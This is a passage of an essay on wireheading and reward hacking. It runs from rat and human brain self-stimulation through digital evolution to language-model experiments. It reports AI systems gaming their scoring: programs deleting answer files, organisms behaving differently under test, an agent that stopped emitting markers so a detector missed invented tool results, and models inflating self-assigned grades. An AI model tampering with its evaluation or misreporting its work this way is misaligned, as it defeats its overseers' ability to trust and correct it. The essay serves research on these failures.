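An earlier researcher had suggested that the current made rats feel full. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording when each rat had stimulated itself and later replaying the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so the current had not taken away their hunger or thirst. They had apparently preferred the current to eating and drinking. The eight rats that went hungry apparently differed from the rest in where their electrodes were. Seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in a region where those fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle.

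### People at the button

*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* lists cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and bottlenose dolphins among the animals used in self-stimulation studies before 1963. That year, a group under the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University published a self-stimulation experiment on a 35-year-old man. Heath's most notorious patient was B-19, a gay man whom Heath tried to make heterosexual. B-19 could press a button to stimulate his own brain, and Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures of 900, 1,200 and 1,500 presses in three sessions, one of which lasted three hours. B-19 protested each time Heath took the button away.

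*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

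These subjects may not all have felt intense pleasure. According to Gizmodo, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge reviewed B-19's records and doubted that he had, since a button that gave real satisfaction shouldn't need pressing every few seconds. Heath had already reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients pressed at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One said that the current brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing to try to retrieve it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes similar evidence from drug studies. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine in the brain, doesn't make ordinary people rate their experiences as more pleasant, and surges of dopamine after a dose of amphetamine correlate more closely with how much people want more of the drug than with how much they like it.

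Whether the subjects enjoyed it matters a great deal to them, but it was wireheading either way.

These results count against the idea that evolved creatures generally resist wireheading. Olds's rats learned to work the pedal within a minute or two when the electrodes were at the best sites. Pope argued that a trained AI system should be compared with an individual animal's learning rather than with natural selection, and by that comparison animals resist wireheading poorly.

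### Why it is rare in the wild

The simplest reason most animals don't stimulate their own reward systems is that they lack access to them. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests that most animals don't fake their rewards because they don't know how, and do so only by accident, for instance when they come across a drug. Olds's rats support this, except that they didn't need to know anything about electrodes or brains once they had a pedal, which they would step on anyway while looking out of the box's only opening. The skull prevents an animal from stimulating its brain this way unless something connects the brain to the outside.

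Satiation also limits self-stimulation, but only some kinds. Olds found that one rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or the whole day. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted. This may be because current in the hypothalamus enters the reward system past the point where satiation acts.

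Other rewards depend on what an animal believes. For example, an animal feels relief when it believes it has escaped from a predator. Tomasik points out that it can't get this relief by deciding to believe it is safe, because the parts of the brain that make decisions can't directly rewrite beliefs. Similarly, the pleasure of being loved requires believing that somebody loves you, whereas some sexual pleasure comes from little more than touches and sights, which are easy to imitate.

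People do find ways around this. Someone can join a cult expecting to come to believe its comforting doctrines, or turn to a favourite news source to have an unwelcome fact explained away. These methods are slow and unreliable, and a person who can plan far enough ahead to use them may notice the drawbacks. Tomasik gives the example of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make its user believe that all was well with the world. Tomasik thinks people would refuse it because their families would still need them. This is the "before" kind of judgement, in which an agent judges a change by its present goals. It protects people who see the choice in advance, but it did little for the woman with the stimulator, who knew what was happening to her and still asked for the device back.

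### Pain that has no off switch

An animal could also tamper with its internal reward by suppressing unpleasant feelings such as pain. This should be attractive, since pain often interferes with what an animal wants to do. A hungry animal with a thorn in its foot would hunt better today if it could turn the pain off.

Gwern has collected cases of people who can't feel pain, many of them from the surgeon Paul Brand, who spent much of his career treating leprosy. One, a girl named Tanya, was born with the condition. As a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. Burns and bites gave her a tingling feeling that she rather enjoyed, and she soon found she could get her way by lifting a finger to her teeth as if to bite it. By the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. A woman with the same condition, Miss C., bit off the tip of her tongue while chewing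 as a child, and burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator. She also ruined her knees, hips and spine, which her surgeon attributed to smaller lapses, such as failing to shift her weight while standing or to turn over in her sleep.

The cases of Tanya and Miss C. show how useful pain is and how often it prompts small corrections that nobody notices, but neither of them tampered with anything. Brand's attempt to create a substitute for pain is closer to a test of tampering. His team spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The wearers ignored the warnings, because stopping was inconvenient and the damage lay in the future. When the team added an electric shock, some patients switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

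The patients who switched off the shock were wireheading in the strict sense, since they interfered with the delivery of a penalty. They were adults who knew what the device was for and had seen what happened without it. The evidence comes from one doctor's recollections, and the artificial sensor may have given enough false alarms to make ignoring it reasonable. Even so, the patients switched the shock back on afterwards, which suggests that they still thought it useful in general but didn't want it at that moment.

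Gwern concludes that pain has to be both unpleasant and beyond our control. If the planning part of the mind could dismiss a warning, the warning would fail whenever the plan was wrong, which is when a person most needs it. Gwern adapts a suggestion by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a creature that would enjoy running over burning sand because there was water on the other side. If the water turned out not to be there, the creature would have no reason to stop enjoying the run. With ordinary pain, people can still decide to put up with a needle or saw off a trapped hand, but it keeps hurting until they stop.

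Inherited insensitivity to pain also allows a rough check on part (b). Complete insensitivity is very rare. One Pakistani boy from a group of related families with the condition performed in the street by walking on coals and stabbing himself, and he died after jumping off a roof. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a milder condition, regularly burned and cut herself but lived past 65 and passed one of her two mutations to a son, who often scalds his mouth. We would expect this pattern if selection removes a fault faster the more it reduces survival and reproduction, though a handful of cases can't establish it.

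### Drugs and the plants that make them

Morphine, which comes from a poppy, can turn off pain in a sense. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Gwern quotes, people who take it after an injury often say that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. Drugs are the best natural test of part (b) because they reach the reward system without surgery and people have had some of them for a long time.

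In 1997 the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge proposed what is now the standard evolutionary account of drug use. Pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new. They bypass the senses and act on old brain mechanisms, falsely signaling that something good for fitness has happened. On this account, people, like Olds's rats, are vulnerable because selection has not had time to respond.

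The anthropologists Roger Sullivan and Edward Hagen objected in 2002 that exposure to drugs isn't new. Plants make nicotine, cocaine and similar substances largely to poison the animals that eat them. Our ancestors ate plants for millions of years and evolved enzymes that break down many of these poisons. If the exposure is old, the appeal of drugs needs another explanation. Sullivan and Hagen suggested that small amounts had once been useful, perhaps as a source of scarce chemicals that the brain needs, and Hagen later argued that nicotine may help people by killing intestinal worms. A 2014 study of Aka foragers in the Central African Republic found fewer worms in heavier smokers, which fits Hagen's idea but doesn't explain why nicotine is rewarding.

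The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Chewing a leaf gives a small dose slowly, along with a bitter taste, while a cigarette or a syringe delivers a large dose in seconds. Our ancestors may have had long experience of chewing such leaves without ever encountering large, fast doses.

The clearest genetic evidence concerns alcohol. Roughly a third of people of East Asian descent carry a version of the gene *ALDH2* that lets a toxic product of alcohol build up in the body. Drinking makes them flush and feel sick, and they are much less likely than other people to become dependent on alcohol. A version of another gene, *ADH1B*, speeds up production of the same toxin, and its pattern in East Asian populations suggests that selection favoured it. Some geneticists connect its spread with rice farming and the alcohol people could brew from the crop. Others suspect a different advantage,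 such as protection from infection, so the evidence doesn't yet prove that selection acted against drunkenness.

If it did, it worked by adding a punishment for drinking. Neither gene makes alcohol's effect on the brain less rewarding. Brand's team also added a punishment, in the form of a shock, but the drinker can't switch this one off.

Tomasik assumes that addicts leave fewer descendants because they care more about the next dose than about food or sex. That is plausible for a severe addiction early in life, but the effect on reproduction depends on the drug. Most people who die from smoking have already had their children, so selection against a taste for nicotine may be weak even if smoking kills many people.

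### Supernormal stimuli and contraception

Reward and fitness can also diverge when every sensor works correctly. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred fake eggs that were larger and more heavily spotted than their own, and neglected their real eggs to sit on the fakes. He called such objects supernormal stimuli. The birds saw the size and spots accurately, and nothing interfered with their brains. Among their ancestors' eggs, the bigger, spottier ones were probably healthier, and none were ever big enough for the preference's lack of an upper limit to matter.

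The Next Web suggests fast food and pornography as human equivalents of Tinbergen's painted eggs. These cases resemble ordinary reward hacking, except that nobody designed the reward, and selection can correct them only once they become common. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many species that have long suffered from this have learned or evolved to throw the strange eggs out, but Tinbergen's birds had no such history with painted eggs.

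Contraception separates reward from fitness more completely. Sex is pleasurable because, for most of our ancestors, it led to children. A couple using a condom have the pleasure and closeness without the pregnancy, and their senses haven't been deceived. Tinbergen's bird might do better if it understood its situation, but the couple already understand theirs and don't want a child.

### Whether humans are a success for evolution

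This is why contraception has become the usual example in an argument about what evolution achieved with humans. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, holds that people don't pursue genetic fitness, even though selection for fitness produced them. When people became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares also asks whether you would agree to die and be replaced by something that worked tirelessly to spread your genes. A creature that valued only fitness would gladly accept, but almost everyone would refuse.

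Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) replies that motives don't matter. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for reproductive success, Cannell gives humans more than 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn creatures against reproduction, we should find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out, and we find none. Some people do pursue something like fitness, such as the old nobility with their concern for bloodlines, so their genes could spread if other motives stopped leading people to reproduce.

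In the discussion below the essay, one critic objected that Cannell had chosen the wrong score, because selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total. Cannell answered that the choice didn't affect the argument, because humans had done well by any reasonable score. Another participant pointed out that, by the critic's standard, a gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten would count as a success if all ten carried it. The critic held that selection can indeed spread a gene that drives its species to extinction, much as it spread trunks even though they left every bush with less fruit.

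| Measure | What it counts | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Motive (Soares) | Whether people act in order to spread their genes | Mostly they don't |
| Numbers (Cannell) | Living humans, or copies of human genes | Far more than any other great ape |
| Share (Cannell's critic) | A gene's frequency compared with its rivals in the same species | Depends on the gene |

The last two measures can move in opposite directions for the same gene. If a population grows from 1,000 to 10,000 while the share carrying some gene falls from 50% to 10%, the number of carriers doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the gene has become less common relative to its alternatives. The share measure also can't be used to judge humanity as a whole, because whenever one version of a gene gains share, other versions lose the same amount.

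Soares and Cannell can therefore both be right about the facts. But a large population is weak evidence that evolution kept human motives in line with fitness. Another participant proposed measuring success by total body mass and noted that cattle exceed humans by that measure because we breed them for food. Humans owe much of their own numbers to farming and medicine, which people developed mostly to feed themselves and stay well. The absence of ruins doesn't prove much either, since we know of only one species that reached this stage, and Cannell concedes that we could not be here to ask if our own had failed.

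One participant, who put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, expected selection to counteract contraception. Groups with few children would give way to groups with many, until people came to love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another replied that birth rates have mostly followed culture, which spreads between groups and changes much faster than genes do. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago.

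## Experiments with evolving programs

Two or three generations of people are too few to show what selection will do about contraception. A population of computer programs can go through hundreds of generations in a day, and researchers can inspect every program afterwards. In these experiments, called digital evolution, programs produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and some leave more copies than others.

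### Written and unwritten fitness

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, distinguish two common designs. In one, the researcher writes a fitness function and the computer breeds from the highest-scoring programs, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. To evolve a walking robot, for example, the researcher might score each robot by how far it gets before it falls. Engineers mostly use this design. In the other, nobody writes a fitness function. Programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and those that make more copies become more common.

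The first design, like the notebook breeder, uses a score to decide which programs reproduce. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) compares this score, called the fitness function, to the reward in reinforcement learning. The second design also has mutation, inheritance and selection, but no such score. If evolution itself resists cheating, cheating should be rare in both designs, but if the lack of a score protects natural selection, cheating should be common in the first.

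### Falling instead of walking

Lehman and colleagues gathered accounts from the researchers who ran the experiments. One of them, Karl Sims, published work in 1994 on virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so the fitness function scored each creature's average speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and simply fell over. A tall body stores energy that a fall turns into speed, and in such a short life one fall was enough for a good average. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims fixed the experiment by giving each creature time to settle before the scoring began.

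The simulator measured the creatures' speed correctly, so this was ordinary reward hacking. Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump, at first scoring each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes produced tall towers that scored well without moving. To rule out the towers, Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold because creatures with a heavy head on a long pole toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

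Other researchers had similar trouble:

| What the researchers wanted | What the program scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth braking for aircraft landing on a ship | Low force on the aircraft | Force so great that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero |
| Stable arrangements of carbon atoms | Low energy | All the atoms at a single point |
| Good play at five-in-a-row | Matches won | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |
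| Good play in an Atari game | Points | A series of moves that kept the game on one level while points piled up |

The braking program came close to wireheading because it made the measurement fail. The five-in-a-row player shows the risk of using victory as an outer criterion, as Jaderberg and colleagues did for their capture-the-flag agents. It did win, since a program that crashed forfeited the match, but its play was worthless. The Atari player came from evolution strategies, a method that randomly perturbs a network's parameters and moves towards the better-scoring variants. Researchers have since applied this method to language models. The player raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by using a bug that the game's original developers hadn't known about.

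### Deleting the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving new versions of it. Its fitness function usually counts how many tests each version passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

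In a third case, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran. When the files were missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

This was wireheading by an evolutionary process, because the program destroyed part of the apparatus that measured it. The program didn't need to want a high score or know what the files were for, because evolution tries many altered programs and one of them happened to delete those files.

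The case also differs from the rat at the lever because deleting the files helped the program's rivals as much as the program itself. Once every program has a perfect score, the Price equation's covariance between fitness and any trait is zero, so selection stops. The program therefore gained no lasting advantage, and the population could no longer improve. A single agent in reinforcement learning has no such rivals, so its next update can make it more likely to tamper again.

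### Playing dead

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms that copied themselves. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster, and so made copies faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations, and needed to keep the copying rate from improving while he did. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

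Copying rates held steady at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. In the main environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

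Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performs such a task with probability $q$ has a probability of $1-q$ of skipping it during the test and surviving, so even at $q = 0.9$, one in ten survives. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that survived its test could pass the faster copying on to all its unmutated descendants, which were not tested.

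Ofria's final fix removed the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent, and the system deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. An organism could now survive only by actually copying itself no faster than its ancestors had, as Ofria intended.

### A population without a score

The ecologist Tom Ray set out to evolve programs without scoring them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that organisms can't "invent their own fitness functions" when a simulator picks the survivors by criteria written in advance. His system, Tierra, is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself.

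Ray calls the programs creatures, and each gets a slice of processor time in turn. It finds its own beginning and end, works out its size, reserves a block of free memory and copies itself there. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing creatures, generally the oldest and those that make the most errors. Bits occasionally flip at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The memory fills up with about 375 creatures, each of which needs about 800 steps to make a copy. Ray's laptop ran 12 million steps an hour, enough for roughly 40 generations.

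Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Ray traces one of them to a single flipped bit. In the original program, one pattern of four instructions marks the start of the copying routine, and a slightly different pattern marks the end of the creature. The flipped bit turned the first pattern into the second. The mutant therefore calculated its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that length, which lacked the copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets creatures read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so they ran a neighbour's copying routine. They also had less to copy, which made them strong competitors.

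Evolution then produced 79-instruction creatures that resisted these parasites, followed by parasites that could overcome the resistance. The creatures Ray calls hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's stored location and size with the hyper-parasite's instead of returning control. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and came to dominate the memory. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, which "cheaters" then invaded.

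None of this is reward hacking, since no creature had a score to inflate. Ray himself wanted to produce increasing diversity and complexity, and the parasites helped him do it. If he had wanted creatures that did their own copying, the 45-instruction parasite would have been as disappointing as Sims's falling towers. The invaders of the groups did cheat in the biologists' sense, because they exploited cooperation, as a cancer cell does.

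The hyper-parasite comes closest to wireheading, because it falsifies a record that another creature relies on. A cuckoo similarly deceives the birds that raise its young. But both gain real offspring this way, rather than falsifying a count of their offspring.

Tierra does have some written scores, however. Creatures sit in the reaper's queue, and each error moves a creature closer to death. Successfully executing either of two difficult instructions moves it further away. In principle, a creature could execute these instructions solely to prolong its life. Ray expected similar behaviour towards the operating system as a whole: "Algorithms will evolve so as to exploit these features to their advantage."

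Even in experiments where researchers choose a fitness function, selection can favor traits that the function doesn't reward. In early work on evolving programs, the programs filled with code that did nothing and kept growing until the experiments ran very slowly. The useless code didn't raise a program's score, but random changes were more likely to land in it and do no harm, so programs with a lot of it left more undamaged offspring. It also slowed further improvement, because fewer mutations changed what a program did.

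### What the anecdotes can establish

These cases are not a random sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researcher intended, so we can't calculate how often fitness functions fail.

Ordinary papers have the opposite bias, because researchers tend to fix the loophole, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues add that these surprises often have little to do with a paper's research question. They think digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. This is a judgement from experience, and they suggest a survey to measure how common such surprises are.

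The missing rate matters less for the claim that evolution avoids wireheading. Even if the file deletions were rare, they are enough to refute a general version of that claim.

### Language models as the source of mutations

In newer systems, a language model reads a promising program and writes an edited version. A scoring program evaluates the result, and the best versions go into the next round. A model that understands code can find both improvements and scoring loopholes that random changes would almost never produce.

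Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, provide something closer to a rate. They reexamined 600 logged runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. The scoring programs for three of the five tasks accepted programs that skipped most of the work. On one of these tasks, scheduling 300 transactions, a winning program scheduled only 3. It scored 5.06 times as high as the best program the same model had written independently, without evolution. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

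Exploits inflated the best score in three of the fifteen combinations of task and method. On another task, they would have produced the best score in three more if Oved and colleagues had not screened them out. The set of tasks is small, but the runs were not chosen for being amusing.

Selection also spread the exploits. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, which apparently none of the 8,000 independent programs found. So the evolutionary process does contribute to exploits, by copying and building on a loophole once it finds one. On the same task, however, one of the three search methods produced 40 winners that all scheduled every transaction.

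Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one of the best-known systems of this type. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used it for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Each experiment needs a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, yet reward hacking was a frequent cause of failure, and one user said that when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

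Another user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The programs are in Python, which lets a programmer define a new type of object and how its length is computed. An evaluation function that measures such a list therefore runs code that the candidate supplied and gets a false length. This is wireheading in the strict sense, even though the system could not change the evaluation function the mathematician wrote.

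Oved and colleagues found a similar gap in a task about sending data cheaply across a network. The simulator calculated the cost from network data included in the submitted plan instead of from the real network, so a plan could lower its calculated cost by altering that data. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolving programs chose which items a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check that each program's list of items was the right length, and programs exploited this in two different ways.

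Researchers have tried several defences:

- **Reviewing the setup.** Bäuerle and colleagues gave their users an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before a run began. It caught many common ones, but new ones still emerged during the runs.
- **Reviewing the candidates.** *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation. The system doesn't breed from programs that the agent judges to be hacks.
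- **Limiting the edits.** According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reward hacks were much more common, and subtler, when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.
- **Replacing what the program can alter.** In *Progress over Points* (2025), some evolved programs changed the formula that measures a model's errors. The evaluator now overrides it with its own formula.

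Each of these safeguards makes the score harder to exploit, but none removes it. The agent that reviews candidates is another test that a program might evolve to pass.

### Removing the evidence of invented tool use

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose coding agents edit their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of agents and is more likely to choose those with higher scores and fewer offspring as parents. The language model inside each agent stays the same, while the tools and instructions around it evolve. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

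In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a solution to one fault. In very long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. For example, it could report that tests had passed when it had never run them.

To detect this, the system placed special markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Each agent worked on three tasks. On each task, it received one point for showing no invented tool use and, only if it earned that point, a second for using real tools every time it called the model. The agent's score was the average over the three tasks.

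The experiment ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Agents in its line had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped putting the markers in the record, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the model still invented results.

The honest agent came second to one that had disabled the detector. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it. Even with the code hidden, the agents could still edit the part of the system that contained the markers the check depended on.

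### Evolving the evaluators as well

If a fixed evaluator has a loophole, the programs it scores have the whole experiment to find it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

The system divides the search into periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one fixed evaluator grades every agent while rival evaluators evolve. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the fixed evaluator only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have already accepted or rejected. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator. The agents and evaluators share one editable workspace, so a line could in principle evolve a reviewer that gives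 that line's papers high scores whatever their quality. The separate examples are meant to prevent this, and the evolving programs cannot edit the code that runs the scoring.

The most reliable result comes from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that uses ordinary software tests for the final score. The new system's best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator.

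The results for scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best co-evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. But one reviewer accepted only 5% of that writer's papers, while another accepted 86%. No human reviewers saw the papers, so we don't know how much of the gain reflects better science. On olympiad proofs, the best co-evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the co-evolved grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

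Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human ones. In their own system, they collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. Equal rates are a sensible target only if the two sets of papers are about equally good, and the extra reward assumes that the older reviewer was wrong to accept the collected papers.

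In this system's arms race, the evaluators change, but a written score based on examples with known answers still determines which one wins. In Tierra, parasites and hosts put pressure on each other, and nobody judged either side.

### Whether the score or the process matters

Sims's simulator, GenProg and Tierra all had mutation, inheritance and selection. In Sims's simulator and GenProg, a score decided which programs reproduced, and programs evolved that raised the score without doing the job. In Tierra, which had no such score, programs evolved that exploited one another, but they still succeeded only by producing copies of themselves.

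Ofria's experiment provides the closest comparison because both kinds of selection acted on the same organisms. Under the first two versions of the rule, the organisms concealed their copying rate in the test. In the main environment, only the number of copies counted, so concealment had no benefit and the organisms actually copied themselves faster.

The same kind of score can lead to similar cheating when the process isn't evolution. GenProg's versions of the sorting program passed their tests by returning an empty list, and language models trained by reinforcement learning write expected answers into their code. Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory have a saying, "you get what you select for", which Lehman and colleagues quote as the first rule of that field.

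Protection against reward hacking therefore comes from the absence of a written score, not from evolution itself. Part (a) of the claim, that natural selection has no signal to tamper with, holds for Tierra, except for the reaper's queue, but fails for GenProg. An engineer who replaces reinforcement learning with evolution but keeps the score should expect reward hacking to continue, and selection may spread a hack once one program finds it.

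Without a score, experimenters can't direct evolution toward the task they want done. Tierra had no such score, so nobody could have relied on it to produce a program that sorts a list. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a flock to natural selection on a hillside can end up with sheep that have thin fleeces.

Some written scoring rules also work well. Oved and colleagues audited five tasks, two of which were geometry problems, such as packing circles into a square. The scoring programs for those two tasks checked the finished arrangement itself, and they were the only ones that didn't accept programs that skipped the work. Ofria's last rule was also written, and it succeeded because it measured copying in the environment where the copying took place.

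## Experiments on whether trained models tamper with their reward

Part (c) of the claim is that trained agents have no protection equivalent to natural selection. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the means to tamper with their reward and seeing whether they learn to do so. Africa and Ting did this by letting models mark their own work.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting first worked out when an agent does better by controlling its reward than by doing its task. They assume three things:

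- One action, tampering, always produces the maximum reward of 1.
- Doing the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, and this is less than 1.
- The agent can tamper at every step.

As before, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Tampering at every step is worth $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, or $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing the task once and tampering from then on is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The first plan is better by at least

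$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

If $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, tampering at every step earns a discounted total of 10, and starting with one step of honest work lowers the total to 9.2. Tampering loses its advantage only if honest work earns the maximum reward. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agent, this one is certain that it can tamper.

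This tells us which behaviour earns the most, but training doesn't always find that behaviour. To see whether it would, Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. A program scored each summary by the wording it shared with a reference summary. Training used REINFORCE and ran for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

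| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What it receives as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The last two conditions used the same instructions, so a difference between them should come from control of the reward, not from self-grading itself.

When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. The true score in the control condition was about 0.20.

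Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score. With self-graded reward, it reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that on an ambiguous task, the certain reward from a high grade looks better early in training. The difference may also arise because inflation can't exceed 1 minus the average true score, so a model that judges most reviews correctly has little room to inflate.

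Separating the grade from the reward reduced inflation on reviews and arithmetic to about zero or below, but on summaries it was still about 0.55. More than half of the 0.92 inflation on summaries therefore occurred without any incentive, and control of the reward accounts for the other 0.37. The 0.55 may also overstate the models' overconfidence, because a good summary can share little wording with the reference, and a model that gave such a summary 0.7 would look badly overconfident.

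Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating the grades it gave itself. Africa and Ting infer from this that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward. But correct answers brought no extra reward in this condition unless they also led the model to grade itself higher, so Mistral may have just kept a skill it already had.

Results varied much more when *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so a high rating reinforced the answer before it but did not directly reinforce the habit of rating highly. Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have feelings, one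 produced hyphenated word salad, and another produced a model that awarded itself "a full Band 10/10" in its answers. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it suggests that a model that sets its own reward won't always develop the same behavior.

### A test that the model supplies

Letting a model grade itself makes tampering artificially easy. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), including Turner, used a task closer to ordinary programming. The model is given a list of whole numbers and must write an expression that uses each number once to reach a target. It returns a solution and code to test that solution, and it earns full reward if the solution passes the model's own test.

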